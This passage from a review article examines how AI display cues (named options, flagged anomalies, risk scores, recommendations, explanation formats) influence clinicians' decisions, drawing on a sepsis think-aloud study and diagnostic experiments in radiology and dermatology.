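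It is better to test this prediction with a case in which nearly every doctor gives the same treatment, with or without the cue. Looking only at doctors whose decisions stayed the same would be a mistake, because the cue helps determine which doctors those are. The prediction would be wrong if doctors who saw the cue reported the same confidence, ordered the same tests and planned to check the patient at the same time as those who did not, and if this held for several cues.

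In sepsis, researchers would also have to ask why a doctor gave fluid, because doctors sometimes give a small amount partly to test how the patient responds.

### 5. The same cue works differently before and after a first impression

A cue that arrives before the doctor has recognised the situation can help determine what the doctor recognises, but by the time a later cue arrives, the doctor already has expectancies. Similarly, in the default-interventionist version of dual-process theory, an early cue can help trigger the intuitive answer, while a late one usually has to prompt reflection to change it. The parallel version gives less reason to expect timing to matter, because analysis is under way from the start.

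Apart from that version, the theories agree that timing matters, but when a cue has the most effect depends on the kind of cue. A wrong suggested diagnosis should do more harm early, when the doctor has no competing impression. An anomaly should have more effect later, once the doctor has an expectancy it can violate. A list of options should help most in between, when the doctor has some idea of the case but no workable plan.

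The reliance formula requires an initial judgment, so it does not apply to a doctor who sees the display first. One could extend the account by weighting advice differently at different times, and the results of Rader and colleagues show that order matters. *Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people who decided before seeing advice were more accurate than those who saw it first. Bad advice had less influence on those who decided first, and they did not resist good advice. Both groups did better than people who received no advice.

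In Sánchez's similar account of good AI use, the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system and then treats its output as one item of evidence. This sequence suits recommendations better than lists of options. Hiding the display until the clinician has a plan offers some protection against bad advice, but it may also make the clinician less likely to take up a good option they had missed.

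The two reasoning theories predict that some cues will gain influence and others will lose it when they are shown after doctors give a first impression rather than before. Researchers could test this prediction by varying when each of several cues appears. If the timing made no difference for any cue, the prediction would be wrong. If a late display reduced the effects of all the cues by the same proportion, the result would fit a reliance account in which doctors give the AI less weight once they have made up their minds.

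### 6. Experience changes which cues work

At the plastics factory, firefighters on the roof reported that it felt spongy, which can mean that fire is burning directly underneath. This cue is useful only to someone who has walked on enough roofs to recognize it, because any roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter. The commander therefore went up to check, found that the roof was spongy, and ordered everyone off.

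In RPD, experience gives clinicians expectations and a stock of typical actions. In dual-process theory, practice turns slow analysis into quick recognition, so senior doctors respond at once to cues that junior doctors have to work through. In both theories, experience need not weaken the influence of every cue, but RPD is more specific about which cues should gain influence.

Naming a treatment should help junior doctors more, since they think of fewer options on their own. Pointing out an anomaly should prompt more reassessment among senior doctors, who know what it might mean, but only if they haven't already noticed it. A fair test would need anomalies that are hard to see in the chart alone, such as a difference between Richard and 100 similar patients.

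A pure reliance account does not cover cues that come without advice. It usually predicts that experts follow advice less because they have better reason to trust themselves, though only half of the relevant studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues found this. One could extend the account to all cues by assuming that experts discount everything the AI shows them.

An invented example shows how to distinguish a general discount, where every cue has less effect, from a change in which cues have an effect. Suppose naming diuretics increases the share of junior doctors who consider them by 30 percentage points, and the share of senior doctors by 10 points.

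| Effect of a flagged anomaly on the share of doctors who reassess the patient | Junior doctors | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| If experts discount every cue equally | +15 points | +5 points |
| If experience changes which cues work | +10 points | +25 points |

In the first row, the flag loses two-thirds of its effect with experience, just as the named treatment does. If researchers found this pattern across several kinds of cue, the sixth prediction would be wrong.

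In 1988, Klein and colleagues suggested that the value of a decision aid might depend on the user's experience. Sivaraman and colleagues also call for research on whether the same cues influence people differently depending on their expertise.

### Is every cue a small piece of advice?

A defender of the reliance account could reply that every cue is really a small piece of advice with its own weight:

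final decision = first judgment + w₁ × (a₁ − first judgment) + w₂ × (a₂ − first judgment) + …

Here a₁ is the action the first cue implies and w₁ is the weight the doctor gives it. If this is right, studying separate cues describes reliance in more detail but does not reveal a new kind of influence.

The reply works well for information about what other doctors did. If 70 of the 100 patients most like Richard received diuretics, the display points to diuretics almost as clearly as a recommendation would. The weight given to such information can also reflect the amount of evidence behind it. *Seeking advice* reports that people gave more weight to advice based on more opinions.

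The reply also works for a plan's predicted outcome. If the display shows that 20% of similar patients died with diuretics and 30% without, most doctors will see that this supports giving diuretics. Researchers can say in advance which action each of these cues supports and then measure how far doctors move towards it. The reply is less convincing if other doctors were evenly split or the plans had equal outcomes, because the display then supports neither action, though it may reassure a doctor that either is reasonable.

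The effect of a list of options without a recommendation is harder to explain as reliance on advice. Suppose the list offers giving 500 ml of fluid, no change, or removing 500 ml, and the doctor starts from no change. If each option has a weight of 0.2, they shift the decision by +100, 0 and −100 ml, for a net change of zero. But if the doctor had already thought of giving fluid and not of removing it, the list has added removal as a possibility.

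A defender of the reliance-on-advice account could say that doctors give more weight to an option they had missed. But the weight would then depend on what the doctor already had in mind rather than on how much the doctor trusts the AI, and that is the recognition-primed decision (RPD) explanation.

A better defence is that doctors may treat a place on the list as a mild endorsement, assuming that nobody would include a treatment that made no sense for the patient. Researchers could check this by telling some doctors that the list is the same for every patient. If the effect disappeared, the list was working as implied advice, but if these doctors still considered diuretics more often, a reminder was enough.

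It is unclear what action a flagged anomaly advises. One doctor may take Richard's high oxygen requirement as a reason to remove fluid, and another as a reason to look for a new infection. If researchers infer the advice from what each doctor did, they can explain any result as reliance on advice. A doctor who moved from no change to removing 200 ml might have given a weight of 0.2 to advice to remove 1,000 ml, or 0.8 to advice to remove 250 ml. Researchers would have to say that a doctor who gave fluid received the opposite advice from the same flag.

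Researchers could make the account testable by first asking a separate group of doctors which action the flag implies. If other doctors moved towards that action with one version of the chart and away from it with another, no weight between 0 and 1 could explain both results.

The defender might say instead that the flag only advises the doctor to look at a number. This is reasonable, and researchers could use an eye-tracker to measure how often doctors follow this advice. But following it explains only why the doctor looked at the number, not why they then chose a particular treatment.

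A finding can have a cue weight even if nobody has recommended anything. An account that used only cue weights, as in the lens model, would therefore no longer explain the influence of cues as reliance on advice.

The reply therefore holds for cues that favour a particular treatment, and a broader theory of advice can also explain much of the effect on confidence and timing. Experiments on unendorsed options and flagged anomalies are most likely to show whether cues also have a different kind of influence.

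| Prediction | Do the two theories agree? | Pure reliance account | Result that would refute the prediction | Can "small pieces of advice" explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming an option adds it, mostly before a workable action is found | Yes, but they differ slightly on timing | No effect without advice | Doctors consider the option no more often when a neutral list names it; for timing, the list works equally well after they have a workable plan | Only if doctors treat a place on the list as an endorsement |
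| 2. Surprising cues change more than confirming ones | Partly; dual-process theory also allows doctors to dismiss the surprise | No effect from either | Equally strong confirming and contradicting flags prompt equal reassessment | Partly, if surprising cues imply more distant advice |
| 3. A cue can push a decision away from what the AI implies | Both allow it; RPD better explains how | Movement towards the advice or none | The flag does not move doctors away even when the chart gives them a reason | Not if the direction depends on the chart |
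| 4. A cue can change confidence or information-gathering alone | Yes | No influence if the decision stays the same | Several cues leave confidence, tests and follow-up unchanged | Yes for agreeing or distant advice, less easily for cues that favour no action |
| 5. A cue works differently before and after a first impression | Yes, except in the parallel version of dual-process theory | No prediction if the display comes first | Order makes no difference to any cue | Yes, if order changes all the weights alike |
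| 6. Experience changes which cues work | Yes, but RPD is more specific | Experts follow advice less; other cues have no effect | Experience weakens all cues by the same proportion | Only if experts discount all cues alike |

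## The sepsis study of eight AI cues

In their sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues varied what an AI display showed about Richard Sullivan and three other patients. They know of no earlier experiment with so many kinds of AI cue. The study provides its best evidence that a cue can influence physicians who do not follow what it implies. It provides much weaker evidence about the effect of any single cue, because the groups were small and most displays combined several cues.

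### Six teams and 25 physicians

The researchers first watched clinicians work without AI cues. Two researchers joined six intensive care teams on morning rounds at four hospitals in one academic system. A team of 4 to 10 people usually discussed 5 to 10 patients in two hours. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed team members about the day's hardest cases and asked how AI might help.

The clinicians mainly wanted help with complex patients, who often had other problems besides sepsis. Treatment habits also differed greatly between units in the same hospital system. The researchers therefore chose complex patients for the second part of the study and designed a wide range of cues.

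The second part involved 25 fellows, physicians who have finished their general training and are just beginning to make treatment decisions on their own. In a video call of 30 to 45 minutes, each fellow planned treatment for four patients, using no AI for one patient and a different AI display for each of the other three. The researchers assigned the displays at random but used each one only for the two patients for whom it had the most complete information, so each pairing of patient and display had five or six decisions.

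| Patient | Situation | What the original clinicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Deborah Walker, in her 60s | Low blood pressure although already on vasopressors; conflicting signs about whether fluid would help | Gave more than 1 litre of fluid and added a second vasopressor |
| Heather Thompson, in her 50s | Low blood pressure from sepsis, liver failure or both; no urine since admission | Gave between 100 ml and 1 litre of fluid, no vasopressor |
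| Esther Goldberg, in her 80s | Might need a ventilator if she received fluid; new disturbance of heart rhythm | Gave diuretics, no vasopressor |

The physicians imagined that they were preparing for morning rounds and explained their reasoning as if a trainee were shadowing them. They could look at the AI information at any time and use it however they liked. In the script published by Sivaraman and colleagues, the researchers told them that expert clinicians had validated the AI and that its information was generally accurate, though it could make mistakes. This may have made the physicians more receptive to the AI than they would be to an unfamiliar program at work.

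### How the program found similar patients

All the displays used the same machine-learning model. The researchers trained it on half of the records of 30,398 patients with suspected sepsis and used the other half to evaluate it and select the four cases. They divided each record into four-hour steps that contained the patient's vital signs, latest laboratory results and treatments, along with age, sex and earlier diagnoses.

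The program produced its cues in three steps:

1. The researchers corrupted the training records and had the model reconstruct the originals. To do this well, the model had to learn which measurements tend to go together.
2. The trained model turned each patient's condition into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with many dimensions. Patients in a similar condition should be close together on it.
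3. For a new patient, the program found the 100 nearest patients and calculated every cue from their features, treatments and outcomes.

The researchers considered using a separate model for each cue but worried that chance differences between the models would produce inconsistent information. A single model avoids this, but its errors affect every cue at once. If the program matches Richard to the wrong 100 patients, his risk score, his unusual features and the record of what other doctors did will all be misleading in the same way. Three cues that agree may therefore give a doctor much less evidence than they seem to.

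The researchers also chose patients for their unusual positions on the map. Such patients are good tests of judgment, but their nearest neighbours may not resemble them closely.

### Eight cues on seven displays

| AI cue | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Consistent features | Up to three features that the patient had most in common with the 100 similar patients |
| Unusual features | The features that differed most from those of the similar patients |
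| Risk score | The share of similar patients who had a particular outcome, which could be extreme or moderate |
| Difference in risk between plans | Whether similar patients who received a plan had a different risk from the others |
| Common or rare action | How often similar patients received a plan |
| Consensus action | Whether doctors had chosen one plan in more than 60% of similar cases |
| Plan mention | A treatment plan that appeared on the display, with or without endorsement |
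| Recommended plan | A plan that the display presented as best in some way |

The researchers combined these cues into seven displays.

| Display | AI cues it contained |
|---|---|
| Case Features | Consistent features and unusual features |
| Treatment Risk | Risk score for being on vasopressors 12 hours later |
| Mortality Risk | Risk score for dying during the hospital stay |
| Interactive Treatment Risk and Interactive Mortality Risk (two displays) | Plan mention, risk score for the selected plan, difference in risk, common or rare action, and sometimes an implied recommendation |
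| Prior Clinician Actions | Plan mention, common or rare action, consensus action, and sometimes an implied recommendation |
| Treatment Recommendation | Plan mention and recommended plan |

Only the two simplest risk displays contained a single cue. Even so, the Treatment Risk display could remind a physician of vasopressors, because they were the outcome it predicted.

Three researchers then coded the transcripts. They marked each point where a physician formed a hypothesis, expressed uncertainty or proposed a plan, and noted which cues the physician had looked at and whether the AI had clearly contributed. From 544 coded passages they identified eleven patterns of influence. These arose while physicians were thinking of possible plans, reassessing the patient, reacting to an AI plan or choosing between plans. Physicians moved back and forth between these stages.

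### Diuretics and other new ideas

Physicians sometimes considered a treatment simply because they saw it on the AI display, a pattern the researchers call Considering Alternatives. The clearest example is Richard's case, in which every AI display included some mention of diuretics.

| | AI display that mentioned diuretics | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Considered diuretics | 12 of 19 (63%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
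| Gave diuretics | 9 of 19 (47%) | At most 1 of 6 |

One physician usually preferred to watch and wait, and might not have thought of diuretics unless Richard's breathing got worse. After seeing the option, the physician pointed to two facts already in the chart, Richard's positive fluid balance and worsening breathing, and decided diuretics would be reasonable.

The difference in the table is large, but chance could explain it. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 (calculated for this reference, not by Sivaraman and colleagues). If the displays had no effect, the same 13 physicians would have considered diuretics whichever six of the 25 saw no AI. There are 177,100 ways to choose those six. In 12,936 of them (7.3%), none, one or all six of the physicians without AI would have considered diuretics, and each of these outcomes is at least as unlikely as the actual one.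 If just one more physician without AI had considered diuretics, the p-value would have been 0.35.

Even 0.07 probably overstates the evidence, because the researchers noticed this pattern while sorting their codes and might have noticed many others among the four patients, seven displays and several treatments.

Even if the difference is real, the mention of diuretics may not have caused it. Every AI display that physicians saw for Richard mentioned diuretics, so the comparison is between AI and no AI. Some displays also endorsed diuretics. In one example from the appendix by Sivaraman and colleagues, a physician saw that similar patients had a lower risk of death with diuretics, which the researchers coded as a recommendation. Some of the 12 physicians may therefore have followed advice.

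The script also complicates the comparison. Before the first case, the researchers told every physician that a plan would typically cover fluids, vasopressors and diuretics. The six without AI had also heard diuretics mentioned, but only one of them considered diuretics for Richard. If mentioning a treatment in a plan does prompt physicians to consider it, it may matter that they see the mention while thinking about the patient.

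The case fits the prediction that naming an option leads a doctor to consider it. It gives less support to the idea that this happens mainly before the doctor has a workable plan, because the doctor who preferred to watch and wait already had one.

In a second pattern, Inspiration, something surprising on the display led a physician to a new line of thought. One display showed that similar patients did best if doctors stopped both fluids and vasopressors. This confused the physician, who then recalled that patients on ventilators often receive propofol, a sedative that can lower blood pressure. The physician reasoned that the drug might be causing the low pressure and that the sepsis might not be so severe. The physician decided to give some fluid, against what the display implied, and to stop treatment if the sepsis seemed to be improving by itself.

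The surprising result may simply arise because doctors tend to stop these treatments in patients who are recovering, and those patients would do well whether or not stopping helped. A misleading comparison may therefore have prompted the physician's idea about propofol, and the study did not establish whether that idea was right.

The third pattern is Second-Guessing, in which a cue made physicians doubt a plan they had already proposed. One physician wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, but after selecting that plan on the display, saw that almost no other doctor had chosen it and looked for other ways to deal with the excess fluid. Four times, the researchers explicitly observed physicians turning away from a rarely chosen plan.

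A larger experiment gives some reason for caution in assuming that other doctors' choices influence prescribing. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's recommended doses changed their prescriptions by an average of 90 ml of fluid an hour, a statistically significant effect. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed changed them by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. The other doctors' doses differed from the AI's, so this does not show that doctors give more weight to an AI than to colleagues. The experiment also measured average doses, so it could have missed a few doctors who abandoned an unusual plan.

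### A flagged heart condition that led to more fluid

Deborah's case is the best example of a cue that led physicians away from the conclusion it seemed to support. The Case Features display flagged her history of heart valve disease as unusual. Such a history is a reason to be careful with fluid, but according to the written summary of her case, her latest heart scan showed no current valve disease.

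Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time looking for other signs of how well her heart was working. They concluded that the valve problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. Physicians with other displays were often more cautious, and none of the six without AI gave her more than 1 litre. The researchers call this pattern Resolving Contradictions.

The model used structured data such as past diagnoses, but the scan result was in the written summary. This is probably why the model flagged a condition the patient no longer had. The flag was useful because the physicians checked it. A doctor who had not read the summary closely might have withheld fluid because of the flag.

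This is close to the prediction that a cue can push a decision away from what the AI implies when the chart gives a reason. A proper test would have needed another version of Deborah's chart without the scan result. The paper also does not report how many of the four physicians gave more than 1 litre, so they cannot be compared exactly with the six who saw no AI.

The same display also showed consistent features, but the researchers observed no influence from them. This fits the prediction that surprising cues influence clinicians more than confirming ones, although only 10 to 12 decisions involved this display. Physicians may also have found it reassuring that the patient shared a feature with 100 others, but not said so.

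Moderate risk scores instead influenced how much priority clinicians gave to collecting more information, which the researchers call Uncertainty Calibration. When a display gave Heather about an even chance of needing vasopressors, one physician agreed and suggested a quick 250 or 500 ml of fluid to see how she responded. Clinicians on the real rounds also used small treatments as tests, and one told the researchers that "response to treatment is diagnostic information."

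The interview method may have encouraged such trials of treatment. When a physician wanted more tests, the interviewer asked what they would recommend if the results could not arrive before rounds. A small dose of fluid was then one of the few remaining ways to gather information.

### Agreeing, rejecting and adapting

Physicians very often said that they agreed or disagreed with the AI. The researchers found four patterns in what happened next.

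| Pattern | What the physician did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Became more confident in an existing assessment or plan | One planned to give Esther fluid before vasopressors, and felt surer after seeing a prediction that she would not need vasopressors |
| Acceptance | Had no plan yet and adopted the AI's | All six who saw the recommendation to wean Richard off his second vasopressor accepted it |
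| Justified Rejection | Rejected the AI's plan and found new reasons for their own | One disagreed with giving Heather no vasopressors, and in explaining why thought of hepatorenal syndrome, a kidney failure that liver disease causes |
| Adaptation | Changed the timing or conditions of the AI's plan | One would add Deborah's second vasopressor only if fluid did not work |

Confirmation was the most common form of agreement. Physicians rarely accepted a plan that conflicted with their first assessment, and did so only when a surprising cue had already led them to a new one.

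All six physicians accepted the plan recommended for Richard, but it probably changed few decisions, because most physicians who saw other displays, or none, also thought he could come off the second vasopressor.

The physician who rejected the AI's plan for Heather would score zero for reliance, although disagreeing with the plan led to a possible diagnosis and a firmer plan. A recommendation can therefore influence a physician who rejects it, but the influence is not necessarily good, because arguing against a recommendation may also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Another physician suspected the same syndrome and doubted that there was enough data for AI to make treatment decisions in such patients.

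Adaptation also appeared in an earlier study by much of the same team. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud about four patients with sepsis, three of them with AI recommendations. They described four kinds of behaviour:

- Ignore: the AI did not affect any of the clinician's decisions.
- Negotiate: the clinician followed some parts of a recommendation and rejected, adjusted or delayed others.
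- Consider: the clinician either accepted or overrode each recommendation.
- Rely: the clinician accepted some part of the recommendation in every decision.

Fifteen of those 24 were attending physicians, the most senior doctors in intensive care, so partial acceptance is not limited to fellows. The earlier study gave each clinician one label, whereas the newer one traced separate thoughts, so it could record a physician adapting one part of a plan and rejecting another.

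### Choosing between plans

Physicians who had several plausible plans in mind sometimes used the AI to choose between them. The researchers call this Plan Preference and illustrate it with one physician's decisions about Richard.

The physician first planned to give Richard no fluid and stop his second vasopressor. The interactive display had too few similar patients to give an estimate for this plan, and gave estimates only if the physician selected some fluid or diuretics. Diuretics showed a lower average risk of death than the other fluid options, so the physician chose them, although it felt "bold" to remove fluid from a patient on vasopressors. The physician then decided to keep both vasopressors, since there was no hurry to stop them.

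The display changed both parts of the plan, but only the diuretics matched a recommendation on the screen. The missing estimate may also have mattered, because it left the physician comparing only the plans for which the program had data.

In Esther's case, many physicians were choosing between fluid and vasopressors. The consensus cue showed that most doctors had not given vasopressors to similar patients, and every physician who saw it gave fluid. But doctors who withheld vasopressors did not necessarily give fluid. Esther's original clinicians gave neither and used diuretics.

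The last pattern, Acknowledging Equipoise, occurred when the display showed no meaningful difference between plans. Equipoise is the clinical term for when no treatment is clearly better. When different vasopressor plans for Deborah showed no significant difference in mortality, one physician concluded that "you could have done anything here" and felt reassured. Another inferred from a lack of consensus among doctors that there was probably no single right answer. Physicians who saw such cues were more likely to commit to a plan than to try something small and wait.

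This reassurance can be false. Suppose 50 of the 100 similar patients received one plan, 50 received another, and about 30% died overall. The death rates would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant, so one plan could be much more dangerous than the other and the display would still show no difference.

The example supports the prediction that a cue can change a physician's confidence without changing the treatment. The only evidence is physicians' comments about their confidence. The researchers also asked them to rate it from 1 to 10 after every case, but the paper does not compare those ratings between displays.

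### When physicians wanted AI cues

Clinicians in both parts of the study distinguished decisions that protocols largely settle from decisions left to their own judgment. At the first suspicion of sepsis, they were quick to start fluids, vasopressors and antibiotics, because guidelines and hospital rules call for them and delay is dangerous. They thought AI cues were unlikely to change their actions at that point, and wanted a display to confirm that they were following the guideline. One suggested a tool for people who have not memorised it.

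After that, how much fluid to give is largely up to the clinician. Several senior clinicians on the rounds said they had their own approach and colleagues would do something different. One described a specialised unit as an "evidence-free zone." Festor and colleagues found that first doses varied widely among physicians who had identical information about a simulated patient, which also suggests that personal judgment plays a large part. Clinicians try to make the decision more objective by using ultrasound, or by raising a patient's legs to see whether the returning blood improves circulation, but they can interpret the results differently.

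Removing treatments is discretionary too. Clinicians often withdrew them one at a time to make sure the patient stayed stable. The physician who gave Richard diuretics while he was on vasopressors found it helpful to see that this combination was associated with better survival. When patients had not improved after several days, clinicians were less sure what was wrong, and some wanted a prompt to stop and reconsider.

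The researchers concluded that AI cues should focus on decisions that vary between doctors and that guidelines leave open. But many physicians found some of the cases straightforward, even though the researchers had chosen the four patients for their complexity. A designer therefore cannot tell from the chart alone whether a doctor will welcome help.

Physicians also valued a cue more if it matched their current goal. One thought mortality was the right outcome to predict, because nothing else matters if the patient dies. Another was thinking about how to get patients off vasopressors and did not always consider their risk of death. Several physicians wanted to see unusual features only after forming their own impression. One would treat Heather as if her heart rate were normal, and think harder about the flagged rate only if things did not go well. These preferences are consistent with the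 prediction that timing matters, but the researchers did not vary the timing. Physicians chose when to open the AI information, and those who opened it late may have differed from those who opened it early.

The AI cues physicians wanted were not always the ones that influenced them. One physician was annoyed by options that no reasonable doctor would choose, and wanted the program to predict the physician's choice and delete irrelevant options. For Richard, such a program might have deleted diuretics, which most physicians without AI did not consider. It is hard to remove useless options without also removing good ones that the doctor has overlooked.

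For complex cases, physicians most wanted concrete figures about treatments and outcomes from identifiable studies or relevant groups of patients, rather than a broad recommendation. One physician called this "true data". One found such figures useful because no study had answered the question. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that statistics from similar patients could meet this need.

Such figures can still mislead, because doctors chose those patients' treatments partly according to how sick they were. Physicians also don't like every kind of evidence from past patients. In the eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians rated an explanation based on training examples at 1.4 out of 4, well below their rating for explanations in general.

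### Finding influence in what physicians say

The researchers identified influence mainly from what physicians said. Nagendran and colleagues point out that speaking aloud adds mental work and can change how people approach a task. Explaining a decision to a trainee may also encourage Type 2 reasoning. The study could therefore overstate how much physicians reason about AI cues and miss cues that influence them quickly and without their noticing.

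People can also be wrong about what influenced them. In the experiment with 86 doctors, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors rated the AI's explanations and how closely they followed the explained advice. The doctors gave these ratings afterwards. Comments made during a decision may be more accurate, but they are still self-reports.

Sivaraman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking for influence that physicians did not report. In Richard's case, physicians who saw diuretics mentioned tended to give them, even though they described the AI's role in different ways. Elsewhere the researchers relied on physicians' own accounts, so if someone agreed with a cue but denied that it had affected the decision, they did not count it as Confirmation. Each rule is reasonable, but using both makes it hard to compare how often the patterns occurred.

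At least two researchers coded each transcript and resolved disagreements by discussion. The paper does not report how often they agreed before discussion, so readers cannot tell how much the eleven patterns depend on this team's judgment.

### How independent were the cues?

The study most strongly supports the idea that AI cues can influence physicians who don't accept them. Physicians gave Deborah more fluid after a flag that seemed to count against it, and others found new hypotheses or reasons while rejecting an AI plan. Reliance on advice alone cannot explain these cases.

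The researchers assigned displays at random, but the evidence for each cue's separate effect is weak because the displays differed in several cues at once. Deborah's physicians saw consistent features beside the unusual ones, and Richard's saw plan mentions with various other cues. The eye-tracking study had the same problem because physicians saw four explanations together. Nagendran and colleagues estimate that they would have needed at least ten experimental groups to separate the effects of the four explanations.

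The study's comparisons cannot show whether a cue has a constant effect. According to the framework, cues have consistent patterns of influence, a more modest claim that the results only partly support. After seeing a difference in risk between plans, physicians found a new idea, doubted their plan, became surer of it or chose the plan with the better outcome. They accepted, adapted or rejected recommended plans. If one cue can have such different effects, a designer needs to know when to expect each of them. Unusual features and moderate risk scores had a narrower range of effects, but this finding is based on few decisions.

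All 25 physicians were fellows, so the study cannot show whether experience changes which cues work. The senior clinicians on the rounds discussed AI but did not use the displays.

The researchers did not measure whether any cue improved decisions. Comparing the physicians with the original clinicians does not help much, because nobody knows which plan would have been best for each patient. The flag moved Deborah's physicians towards what her clinicians had done. Richard's physicians departed from his clinicians' plan when they gave diuretics, and those who gave Esther fluid did the opposite of what her clinicians had chosen.

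## Experiments that change how AI advice is presented

Researchers can measure how a single cue affects the quality of decisions, which the sepsis study could not do, if they use cases with an established diagnosis, keep the AI's advice the same, and change only what accompanies it or when it appears. Several recent experiments on diagnosis resemble this design, but some of them also changed the advice itself when they changed how it was presented.

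### A plain answer, a list or step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case included a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed each diagnosis in their own words.

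One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from GPT-4, which the researchers had asked for a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
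| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw the plain answer (0.3 to 14.2).

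The advice also differed between formats, because GPT-4's diagnosis can change when it has to reason step by step. In one case, a 59-year-old woman with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye's pigmented layer, had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and growths in her liver and spine. The step-by-step answer was melanoma of the eye that had spread. The plain answer was cancer that had spread, probably from the eye. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not mention melanoma, so radiologists who saw the list had worse advice as well as a different format.

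A radiologist who follows the advice gains 5 percentage points from one more correct case in 20, so GPT-4's better diagnoses could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways and got different answers. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain answer. But when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists got 94% of these cases right with it, 96% with the list and 90% with the plain answer. Those who worked alone got 78% right, so these cases were fairly easy and left little room for one format to do better.

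Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the AI's errors. It probably helps more than the list does, but there is little evidence that it helps more than the plain answer, because radiologists in those two groups repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about equally often. The researchers did not have the radiologists' initial diagnoses, so they also could not tell which of these mistakes the radiologists would have made alone. GPT-4 also made few errors. It was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with the plain answer, and the first diagnosis on its list was wrong in seven.

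Step-by-step answers were also longer, averaging 189 words against 63 for plain answers. They went through the patient's findings one at a time, and each finding they mentioned was a separate AI cue that might have reminded a radiologist of something in the case. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these reminders from the benefit of following the argument.

Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses were much more likely to repeat a wrong first diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. They also say the list gave no explicit reasoning for each diagnosis, although every diagnosis in their published example has its own comment.

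The experiment suggests that a list of diagnoses may bring the options it contains to mind but make other options less likely to occur to the doctor. The prediction that naming an option adds it to a doctor's thinking does not account for this possible drawback. The experiment does not test that prediction, because the lists ranked the diagnoses and the published example called the first one the "best fit".

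There is also little sign that experience changes which format works best. Step-by-step reasoning tended to do best both among radiologists with at least 12 years' experience and among those with less. All of them were qualified specialists, so the comparison provides little evidence about beginners.

GPT-4 was an old model when the researchers ran the experiment in late 2025. They expect the differences in accuracy between prompts to shrink as models improve.

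### Four explanations of the same prediction

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, separated the advice from the explanation. Image-recognition programs that they had trained made the diagnoses, and participants saw them in one of four forms:

- the diagnosis alone, with the program's confidence in it
- a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the program
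- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images

The image program predicted the diagnosis and GPT-4V only explained it, so the advice was equally accurate for every type of explanation. When a prediction was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation could still be fluent and support the wrong diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 skin marks were harmless moles or melanomas. The AI was right about 10 of them. Overall, its help raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

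| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| GPT-4V explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

GPT-4V's explanations helped most overall only because the AI was usually right. If people had responded the same way to a less accurate AI, these explanations would have left them worse off than with no help once its accuracy fell below about 61%. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, likewise says in an MIT News article (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*) that a wrong prediction did more harm than a right one did good, and that lay people gained overall because the team had trained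 very good models.

In one example, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole was asymmetrical, which is a recognised warning sign of melanoma but also occurs in harmless moles. The explanation drew people's attention to an ambiguous feature and supplied an interpretation of it, much as a suggested diagnosis changes how doctors read a patient's signs.

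In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without AI and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The gain was largest with the diagnosis alone (25.8 points) and smallest with GPT-4V's explanation (17.7 points), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best" without an explanation, which is true of this sample but may not hold for physicians in general.

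When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and Columbia University, reporting on the version that appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, describes expertise as a firewall. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can't get much worse. If a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, accuracy stays the same even though the physician has followed bad advice. Lay people started at nearly 70%, so their accuracy could drop much further.

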